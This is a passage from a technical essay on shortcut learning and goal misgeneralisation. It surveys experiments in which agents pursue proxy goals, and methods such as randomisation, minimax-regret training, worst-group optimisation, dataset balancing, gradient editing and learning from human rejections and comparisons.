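A little variation was enough in CoinRun, but not in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

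One likely reason is that the cheese's location was random only within the region, so heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese. But location also remained informative when coins were placed in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level, and those agents generalised well. Partial randomisation evidently works in some tasks and not others, and the two experiments also used different agents.

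An agent can also learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the intended goal in training. In a third game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When the proportions were reversed, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which may have made collecting keys the easier goal to learn.

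### Yellow gems and red lines

Randomising one cue can leave others that still predict the goal. In another maze, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random location, so the agent could not use position to find it. The test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, a count that excludes those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It seemed to rely more on colour than on shape.

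*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) re-examined this result with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most of them also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. A computer image stores yellow as red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. Agents that had learned to use the green channel would tend to choose a green line, and those that used the red channel would tend to choose the gem. Which channel an agent used varied with the random seed.

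The channel explanation is incomplete, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in its original choice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of various shapes and colours, then offered them pairs of objects. Unlike in the earlier work, shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour. A designer therefore cannot assume that colour is the cue to randomise. To teach "go to the line", the training data would need lines of many colours and other yellow objects that earn no reward.

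Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one goal object and then on another. They also found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature, an effect that resembles gradient starvation. They did not test randomised cues, but their results suggest that randomising from the start is safer than starting to randomise after the agent has learned a proxy.

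### Searching for the levels that matter

Designers often cannot directly choose the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, because they do not know which levels do. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how rare such levels can be before training fails, and whether a different training objective can compensate.

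An agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. Let p be the share of distinguishing levels in training and q their larger share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. For a two-valued cue, p corresponds to α/2. Let V(π; Λ) be the average true return of π on a mixture of levels Λ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

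Ordinary training maximises average return. In practice it stops at some policy within a tolerance ε of the best. The first theorem states that if p ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and satisfies both

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_train) − ε and V(π; Λ_deploy) < max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − qC.

In words, when distinguishing levels are rarer than the tolerance, training can accept a policy that will fail. The proof is short:

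1. Take a policy that is optimal for the proxy everywhere and, on each distinguishing level, loses more than C of the true return.
2. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing.
3. On a distinguishing level it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most p, which is within the tolerance.
4. In deployment it loses more than C on a share q of the levels, or more than qC on average.

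If p is 1 per cent, ε is 2 per cent, q is 100 per cent and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training could produce this policy, and whether it does depends on the inductive bias.

The alternative objective uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level θ and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

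Training then looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on whichever mixture of levels is worst for it, that is, it solves min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ). By the second theorem, every policy within ε of that minimum satisfies

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε,

however rare distinguishing levels were in the original data. The policy can observe the level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret anywhere. Any policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on the worst mixture, and so on the deployment mixture too. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound becomes looser.

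The comparison is slightly biased towards regret, because the same ε is a much stricter requirement in the second theorem. A policy that fails completely on one level in a million is almost perfect on average but has a worst-case regret of 1. The second theorem guarantees good behaviour if training meets this stricter requirement, but does not guarantee that training will meet it.

Minimising regret is also different from maximising the worst return. If a wall blocks the way to the cheese, every policy gets a low return, so a search for low returns would keep choosing that level even though its regret is zero and the agent can learn nothing from it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes the training as a game between an agent and a teacher that picks levels. If the rewards meet certain conditions and neither player can do better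 by changing only its own strategy, the agent can solve every solvable level.

### Regret in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training data from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and included zero and 100 per cent for comparison.

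Ordinary training drew fresh levels from this fixed mixture. In the corner and chest tasks, agents pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels on which the agent seems to be doing much worse than it could, and train on those repeatedly. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so these levels accumulate in the store. In the corner task, every regret-based method led the agent to pursue the intended goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels and keeps the variants that produce high regret. When given the exact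 best return for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested.

The best return is usually impossible to calculate outside a toy task, so the method has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In the chest task, an agent seldom does well on a distinguishing level by luck, so the estimated regret was too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

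Designers do not need to know the proxy goal to use this approach, but they must be able to generate distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly on them. When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could avoid the proxy only if its edits could create some. Correct rewards may be harder to guarantee, because designers are most likely to have overlooked unusual cases. If the reward is wrong in those cases, searching for high regret could concentrate training on the mistakes. In CoinRun, a person could instead choose between candidate goals directly.

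### Random paint, random light

The same principle applies to texture, which might be a shortcut in ImageNet photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted every training image in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. This keeps the outline of a cat but replaces its fur with arbitrary brushwork. To check that local texture no longer revealed the class, they used a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The correct class was among its five highest-ranked classes for 70.0 per cent of ordinary photographs, but only 10.0 per cent of the repainted ones.

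They then tested a standard network, ResNet-50, on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22 per cent matched the shape after training on ordinary photographs, and 81 per cent did after training on the repainted images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. Training on a mix of ordinary and repainted images, then finishing with ordinary ones alone, raised it to 76.7 per cent.

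Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The rise to 81 per cent may therefore partly reflect worse recognition of texture. That would still be a success if the only aim were to discourage a texture shortcut, but it would not show that the network had become better at recognising shape.

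Networks trained on repainted images were also more robust to noise and many other distortions, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to their greater use of shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested that explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) by training networks on edge maps, which show outlines without texture. Of 400 images with conflicting shape and texture cues, these networks classified 155 by shape, compared with 144 for networks trained on repainted images and 63 for ordinary ones. But training on edge maps did not consistently improve robustness. The variety of styles in the repainted images seems to have produced the improvement, with greater use of shape as a by-product.

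In robotics, randomising a simulator's appearance is called domain randomisation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects. They trained it only on crude simulated images with random lights, camera positions, and colours and patterns on every surface. The network located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

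In their comparisons, performance with 10,000 training images fell sharply if the images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Removing random pixel noise made almost no difference. Removing the other objects from the training scenes raised the average error from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres in tests that included such objects, probably because the network had never been trained to tell the target from other objects.

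The random layer used by Lee and colleagues gives similar variety without a simulator. In CoinRun levels with unfamiliar backgrounds and objects, agents trained with it succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.8 per cent for an earlier augmentation method. The coin was still at the right-hand end of these levels, so an agent that had only learned to run right could have done just as well. Random colours do not break the link between the coin and its position.

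Newer robots still benefit from randomised appearance, and richer variation helps more. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), success rates on door-opening subtasks with unfamiliar visual features were 5 to 20 per cent with no visual randomisation, 65.8 to 70 per cent with random solid colours and lighting, and 81 to 86 per cent with a full range of realistic materials and lighting. *RoboRender* (2026) criticises standard domain randomisation for producing incoherent images that do not match real materials and light, and instead generates realistic video that preserves the geometry of the simulated scene.

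The properties to randomise depend on what will change. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid had to walk under varied lighting and camera positions. Its success rate was 41 per cent without randomisation, 48 per cent with random cameras, 87 per cent with random lighting and 90 per cent with both. By contrast, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which studied robot arms, found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying lighting or background, although varying everything worked best.

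Collecting more varied data does not automatically randomise a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examined robots trained on large collections of smaller datasets, each with little internal variety and markedly different from the others. If one laboratory always films one task from one angle and another films a different task from a different angle, the combined data contain both angles, but a robot can still identify the task from the angle. The pneumonia network's training data, pooled from two hospitals, had the same flaw.

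## When the shortcut is unknown or cannot be randomised

Designers can randomise a cue only if they have identified it and can vary it. When Zech and colleagues trained their pneumonia network, the hospital cue met neither condition. But real data usually contain some examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as pneumonia patients from the hospital where pneumonia was rare. Several methods make these examples count for more. The methods differ in how they find the examples and in how much the designers must already know.

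### Worst-group accuracy

The usual benchmark is the Waterbirds dataset, which has four groups, one for each combination of bird type (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). The background matches the bird in about 95 per cent of the 4,795 training pictures, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 pictures. The table shows invented results for a model that relies partly on the background, tested on 1,000 pictures with a similar imbalance.

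| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99 |
| Waterbird on water | 250 | 240 | 96 |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 30 | 75 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40 |

The model gets 967 pictures right, so its overall accuracy is 96.7 per cent. Its worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last column, 40 per cent. Its average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of that column, 77.5 per cent. A model that used only the background would score 95 per cent overall and zero on both minority groups.

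Worst-group accuracy reveals only the shortcuts used to define the groups. If a model also relied on the branch a bird was sitting on, accuracy on these four groups might not show it, and suppressing the background could even make the model rely on the branch more.

### Making the exceptions count

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, training looks for

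min_θ max_g L_g(θ).

In practice it works as follows:

1. Label every training example with its group, and give all groups the same weight.
2. Compute each group's current loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(cL_g), where c is a small positive constant, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses, and return to step 2.

The method gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. But a large network can memorise a group of 56 pictures, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves the shortcut in place. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the method therefore needs strong weight decay and early stopping. Its developers also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a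 constant. This gives small groups more weight. With C = 1, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.13 and a group of 2,500 gets 0.02.

Just Train Twice (JTT) does not need group labels for the training data:

1. Train a first model with the ordinary loss, and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong in a set E.
3. Train a second model on all the data, multiplying the loss on every example in E by some λ greater than 1.

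This works if the first model's mistakes are mostly exceptions. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated when that is true. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label on a share ρ of the examples, and the first model departs from the shortcut on a share ε of them, equally often in every group. Exceptions then make up

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

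of the errors. If ρ is 0.95 and ε is 0.02, that is 72 per cent. In 1,000 pictures, E would contain 49 of the 50 exceptions and 19 ordinary pictures.

The result depends heavily on the first model. If ε were 0.2, only 17 per cent of the errors would be exceptions. If the first model trained long enough to memorise the exceptions, they would drop out of E. Label errors would also add ordinary pictures to E. In the 1,000-picture example, if 5 per cent of labels were wrong at random, E would gain about 47 mislabelled ordinary pictures, nearly as many as there are exceptions.

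Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes only the last layer:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels, the same number from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to them.

DFR assumes that the earlier layers have learned the intended cue and that the last layer gives it too little weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments with retrained last layers partly support this assumption.

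Held-out data matter most when a group is small. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, kept the earlier layers fixed and refitted the last layer on balanced data, using either held-out or training pictures. On Waterbirds, whose smallest training group has 56 pictures, worst-group accuracy was 92.5 per cent with held-out pictures and 73.8 per cent with training pictures. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 pictures, the figures were 89.4 and 87.6 per cent. One likely reason for the Waterbirds gap is that the network had memorised many of the 56 pictures, so its results on them were a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

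### The labels behind the results

The next table gives worst-group accuracies that Wang and colleagues compiled, along with the group labels each method uses. The figures for earlier methods come from work with different set-ups, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
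| Ordinary training | No | No | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| JTT | No | To choose settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| DFR | No | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | No | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| XRM with Group DRO | No | No | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |

JTT depends heavily on held-out labels, even though it looks like a method for unknown shortcuts. On CelebA, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list its worst-group accuracy as 81.1 per cent when developers can use those labels to choose settings and 40.6 per cent when they cannot, which is below the 44.6 per cent for ordinary training. Puli and colleagues report a similar drop.

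ProME also depends on shortcut labels. It measures how much more closely each training example resembles the average of its own class than that of the other class. It then splits the data at the median of this measure and penalises the network for doing better on one half than on the other. Finally, it refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues tried four variants of the first stage on Waterbirds. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0 to 81.2 per cent before the refit and from 90.3 to 91.6 per cent afterwards. After the refit, a variant without the penalty did as well as the default. Most of the benefit on Waterbirds therefore came from the refit, which requires someone to identify the background as the shortcut and label it.

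XRM is the most interesting method in the table for a designer who does not know the shortcut. It trains two networks on separate halves of the data and treats each network's confident mistakes on the other half as likely exceptions to the shortcut. Group DRO then uses the groups inferred this way. Luo and colleagues, who also work without group labels, cluster the training images of each class by appearance and train an image generator to imitate each cluster. The generator produces extra training images, mostly from rare clusters, and a balanced set for refitting the last layer. This method scored 89.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 85.7 per cent on CelebA. It relies on the shortcut being visible enough to shape the clusters, and a rare cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead.

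### Two validation images per group

Benchmarks like Waterbirds supply plenty of labelled data for choosing settings. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when such data is scarce, as is common in medicine. For four of their five tasks, they used 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of each of these tasks, the shortcut matched the class in 98 per cent of the images, which left 8 training and 2 validation images in each of the two minority groups. The test sets were much larger. The fifth task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, used a natural dataset whose smallest group had 93 training images.

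The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each task, then applied every method to the same biased network. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with correct group labels.

| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
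| Blond hair | Gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Each hospital's colour cast | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Maturity of follicles | Size of the follicle | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions usually did better than either of these.

The set-up put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on 32 of the original training images. In most cases the network already labelled all 32 correctly, so the loss was tiny and the refit changed little. The follicle network initially labelled only 81.6 per cent of its refitting images correctly, and DFR helped it a great deal. Group DRO also started from a network that had already learned the shortcut, although it is normally used from the start of training. The table therefore shows how the methods perform with scarce data and a late start,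 and is not a fair general ranking.

The scarcity also made accuracy hard to measure, a problem that no choice of method avoids entirely. With two validation images in a group, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A model with a true accuracy of 40 per cent on such images will get both right 16 per cent of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80 per cent will miss at least one 36 per cent of the time. If a designer tried 100 settings that all had a true accuracy of 40 per cent, and their errors were independent, about 16 would score 100 per cent.

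Delzer and Bender found that validation scores regularly overstated test performance and, for the task with gender as the shortcut, were sometimes highest for the wrong setting. The problem was worst for the methods with the most settings to tune, because a longer search is more likely to find a model that scores well by chance. Group DRO needed only its weight decay tuned and gave steadier results.

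It was still affected on the smiling task, however, where it scored 4.8 per cent with correct group labels but 40.8 per cent with labels from an automatic tool, even though only a fifth of the images the tool put in one minority group belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to unreliable model selection.

That tool, Spectral Relevance Analysis, clusters heatmaps of the regions a network relied on, and a person then interprets the clusters. It recovered the groups almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. When the shortcut was gender, it often grouped the pictures by background colour, and the researchers could not extract usable labels. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few samples. The background colour and the black bar may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but the researchers had no labels to check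 this.

### Should every word be balanced?

Group methods also need a manageable list of cues, but in language the list might include every word. With k two-valued cues and two classes, there are 2^(k+1) groups. Ten cues would give 2,048 groups, and the Waterbirds training set would have about two pictures for each.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that it should:

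1. Almost any word can appear in a context that reverses its usual effect. A review can use "amazing" sarcastically or after "not".
2. A competent reader would therefore not judge a review by that word alone.
3. So if a single word predicts the label, the correlation reflects how people chose or wrote the examples, and a model that uses it has not learned how words combine.
4. Data for testing language understanding, and presumably for training it, should therefore contain no such correlations.

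"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" calls a task a competency problem if p(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y, whichever single feature xᵢ is present. Real datasets depart from this condition because the people who collect them are biased. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a collector rejects each negative review containing it with probability r. On average, the collector keeps 1 − r negative reviews containing the word for every positive one, so the positive share of those reviews is 1/(2 − r), or 52.6 per cent when r is 0.1.

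Collecting more data the same way does not remove the bias, but it does make it easier to detect. The test statistic for a share p̂ among n occurrences is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

For a share of 52.6 per cent, z is about 0.5 with 100 occurrences, which is indistinguishable from chance, and about 5.3 with 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues ran a three-label version of this test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many of its 28,000 distinct words were linked to a label, including ordinary words such as "there" and "near". The researchers gave a trained model single words in place of sentences. It assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was strongly linked to that label than when the link was weak. On a second dataset, with a different model, the difference was only 2 points.

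*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) accepts the first premise and extends it. A training set might contain four examples: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Every word appears once with each label, so the data satisfy the condition. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If single words are suspect because context can reverse them, pairs of words and longer phrases are suspect too.

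Balancing larger and larger combinations of inputs eventually removes the signal a model needs to learn the task. For example, suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the data are balanced for single inputs, but a model can still learn the rule from the pair. Balancing the pairs as well means adding each one with the opposite label, so the inputs no longer predict the label at all. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing can remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the signal.

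This argument is strong against trying to remove every shortcut by balancing, but weaker against balancing in general. An honest annotator would not label "very good" as both positive and negative, so no sensible curator would balance the data that far. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves grant that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

They also point out that curators of several benchmarks filtered out examples that an existing model answered easily, but larger models soon solved the rest. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, accuracy rose from 47 to 93 per cent within a year or two. Part of that rise may be real progress in understanding, so it does not prove that the new models had found subtler shortcuts.

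Their other objection is that some correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. Writers leave most context unstated, so a reader needs such defaults, even though they have exceptions. Balancing the data to remove these correlations would remove knowledge along with the artefacts.

Gardner and colleagues offer a partial answer by separating two aims. They agree that "amazing" is useful to a system that only has to classify real film reviews, but they object to it when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Relying on "amazing" is a shortcut only where sarcasm and negation are common enough to matter. By contrast, the word "cat" predicts contradiction in SNLI because of how people wrote the sentences, and readers don't need to assume by default that it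 signals contradiction. This makes "cat" a much better candidate for balancing, but a person has to make that judgement because a statistical test flags both words.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer context and let them abstain or ask a question when the context is insufficient. They also suggest giving a pretrained model a few examples of a task, or none, instead of fine-tuning it (training it further) on a large dataset for that task. This reduces the model's exposure to the dataset's artefacts, but a model can learn a proxy from even a few examples, as Gopher did.

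### Does broad pretraining make these methods unnecessary?

A model pretrained on broad data may have learned the intended cue before it is trained on a skewed dataset. If so, it might not need any of these remedies.

Experiments on language models suggest that pretraining helps but is not enough. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets in which two sentences with many words in common usually agree in meaning. They tested the models on HANS and PAWS, where that rule often fails and guessing scores 50 per cent. The large version of BERT scored 73.8 per cent on HANS and 42.9 per cent on PAWS. T5-3B, a newer model with about three billion parameters, scored 78.9 and 51.2 per cent.

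Remedies still helped the pretrained models. On three out-of-distribution tests, a smaller BERT averaged 50.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 63.2 with Group DRO, 62.2 with JTT and 62.8 with DFR. The researchers' own method reached 67.1. It uses a small model's errors to identify exceptions, then blends the internal representation of each ordinary example with that of an exception that has the same label:

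z = (1 − λ)f(xᵢ) + λf(xⱼ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5.

Because the label stays the same while the shortcut cue weakens, training encourages the network to use whatever the two examples share. The method also raised T5-3B's PAWS score to 65.1 per cent.

Image results are consistent with this. Despite pretraining on ImageNet, the networks in Wang and colleagues' refitting experiment reached at most 81.2 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Fitting a new last layer raised this above 90 per cent. The networks already contained the useful information, but the original last layer, trained on skewed data, used it poorly.

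These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the language models also differ in size and design. T5-3B is also small and old by the standards of 2026, and a current model might do much better on PAWS. But the medical tests of GPT-5-generation models showed that scale has not removed the problem everywhere. Pretraining data also contain regularities that a model can use as shortcuts in a new task.

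### Editing gradients in reasoning models

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can take a shortcut by learning to produce the answer without learning the steps. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to detect this from the gradient of each training example. Their method needs no group labels, but it does need a validation set that follows the true rule. It works as follows:

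1. Compute g_s, the gradient on training example s, and g_V, the average gradient on the validation set.
2. Measure their alignment, A = cos(g_s, g_V). A low value means that learning from s does little for the validation examples or makes the model worse on them.
3. Measure R, the share of the gradient's size that comes from the words of the final answer and not from the reasoning steps.
4. Combine them in a score, S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5), and multiply the example's loss by e^(−3S).
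5. If A is below 0.3, remove the part of g_s that lies along g_V. If R is above 0.5, halve the part that comes from the answer.

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.6 and a weight of 0.17. One with A = 0.4 and R = 0.4 keeps its full weight.

The first edit in step 5 replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_V / ‖g_V‖²) g_V.

When A is negative, the formula stops the example from pushing against the validation set, as intended. But when A is between 0 and 0.3, it also removes the small amount of help the example was giving.

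The researchers tested the method on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. On examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the new method averaged 87.9 per cent accuracy across the three tasks, compared with 19.4 for ordinary training, 19.0 for JTT and 36.0 for Group DRO. Reweighting alone reached 40.1 per cent and gradient editing alone 40.5, so the gain came from combining them.

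This is possible largely because of the validation set. Only 30 per cent of the 2,000 training examples had labels that followed the true rule, and the other 70 per cent followed the shortcut. Where the two rules disagreed, most training labels were wrong, and nothing in the training set marked the minority as correct. The validation set supplied that information because all 500 of its examples followed the true rule. None of the eleven comparison methods simply trained on those 500 examples, so it is unclear how much the gradient editing helps beyond having access to them.

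The model had 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as T5-3B. The results were also sensitive to the settings. In the search used to choose them, accuracy where the shortcut failed fell from 74.2 per cent with full-strength projection to 56.4 per cent at strength 0.8. For a large language model, designers would also have to find validation problems that the shortcut cannot solve, which is difficult if they do not know what the shortcut is.

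## Rejecting unacceptable answers

A person can notice that a model's answer is wrong without knowing which shortcut the model has learned. Someone who sees a photograph of a cow on a beach labelled "camel" can reject the label without realising that the model may have relied on the sand. Human judgement is therefore attractive when designers can neither block a cue nor randomise it. But the judgement has to change the model's parameters, which it can do as a corrected label, a negative reward or a comparison between two answers.

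### Following one rejection

Suppose a classifier gives the beach picture a probability of 0.90 for camel, 0.06 for horse and 0.04 for cow. It calculates these probabilities from a score for each answer. A reviewer rejects "camel".

If the reviewer also supplies the right answer, the picture goes back into the training data labeled "cow". A gradient step on the log-loss then raises the score for "cow" in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability.

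If the reviewer rejects "camel" without supplying another answer, training can treat "camel" as an action that earned a reward of −1. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that the score of a rejected answer with probability p then falls in proportion to p(1 − p). The score of any other answer, with probability q, rises in proportion to pq. The table shows the change in each score before multiplication by the step size.

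| Signal | Camel | Horse | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected label ("cow") | −0.90 | −0.06 | +0.96 |
| Negative reward for "camel" | −0.090 | +0.054 | +0.036 |

The negative reward raises the probability of "horse" more than that of "cow", because the classifier already gave "horse" a higher probability. The signal is also weak when the model is confident. If the probability of "camel" were 0.999, the push against it would be only 0.001. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it protects ordinary words that happen to appear in a wrong solution, but it is a drawback when a model follows a shortcut with near certainty.

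Rejection alone can teach a model a lot if it already finds the right answer plausible. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, on 7,500 problems, using only the solutions that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Its accuracy on test problems rose from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent, compared with 74.1 per cent after training only on correct solutions. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 96.9 per cent at least once, the same as before training, so rejection had made it better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. The model trained on correct solutions solved 91.2 per cent with the same number of attempts.

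*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions influenced a model more than other wrong answers. Training on correct answers alone did little to make the plausible wrong ones less likely. Shortcuts often produce plausible wrong answers, such as "camel" for another large animal on sand.

Comparisons work less directly. They train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers and whose scores then train another model. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the usual formula is

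P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Suppose the reward model gives "camel" a score of 2 and "cow" a score of 0 for the beach picture. It predicts a probability of σ(−2), or 0.12, that the reviewer will prefer "cow". The reviewer prefers "cow", so the loss is −ln 0.12, about 2.1. If training could adjust the two scores directly, a gradient step of size 1 would lower "camel" to 1.12 and raise "cow" to 0.88, and the predicted probability would rise to 0.44. After more comparisons, "cow" should score higher than "camel". Reinforcement learning then trains the classifier to give answers with high scores.

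*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model scored each clip by adding up the scores of its moments. To allow for mistakes, the paper assumes that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability of a choice from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The loss from one mistaken choice then cannot exceed −ln 0.05, about 3, even if P for that choice is close to zero.

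The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a comparison cannot mark an answer as unacceptable. If the reviewer has to choose between "camel" and "horse" for the picture of the cow, either choice raises the score of a wrong answer.

### What a rejection teaches

A rejection establishes only that the intended solution does not give this answer to this input. It counts against a shortcut only if three conditions hold:

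1. The input is a distinguishing example, so the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers.
2. The person can see that the answer is wrong.
3. The update changes the rule that the model follows, and does not just memorise the exception.

A classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them instead of by the animal itself. When the picture shows a cow in a meadow, the grass rule and the intended rule both give the answer "cow", so there is nothing to reject. Correcting a different mistake on that picture, such as labelling a brown cow "horse", may even strengthen the link between grass and cows, because the picture contains both. The two rules give different answers for pictures such as a cow on a beach or a horse in a meadow, so these pictures count against the grass rule.

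The same gap affects rewards. Dragan (2024) points out in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that training never penalises a bad feature that does not appear in it. Her example is an agent that first encounters lava after training and has no evidence about whether lava is good or bad.

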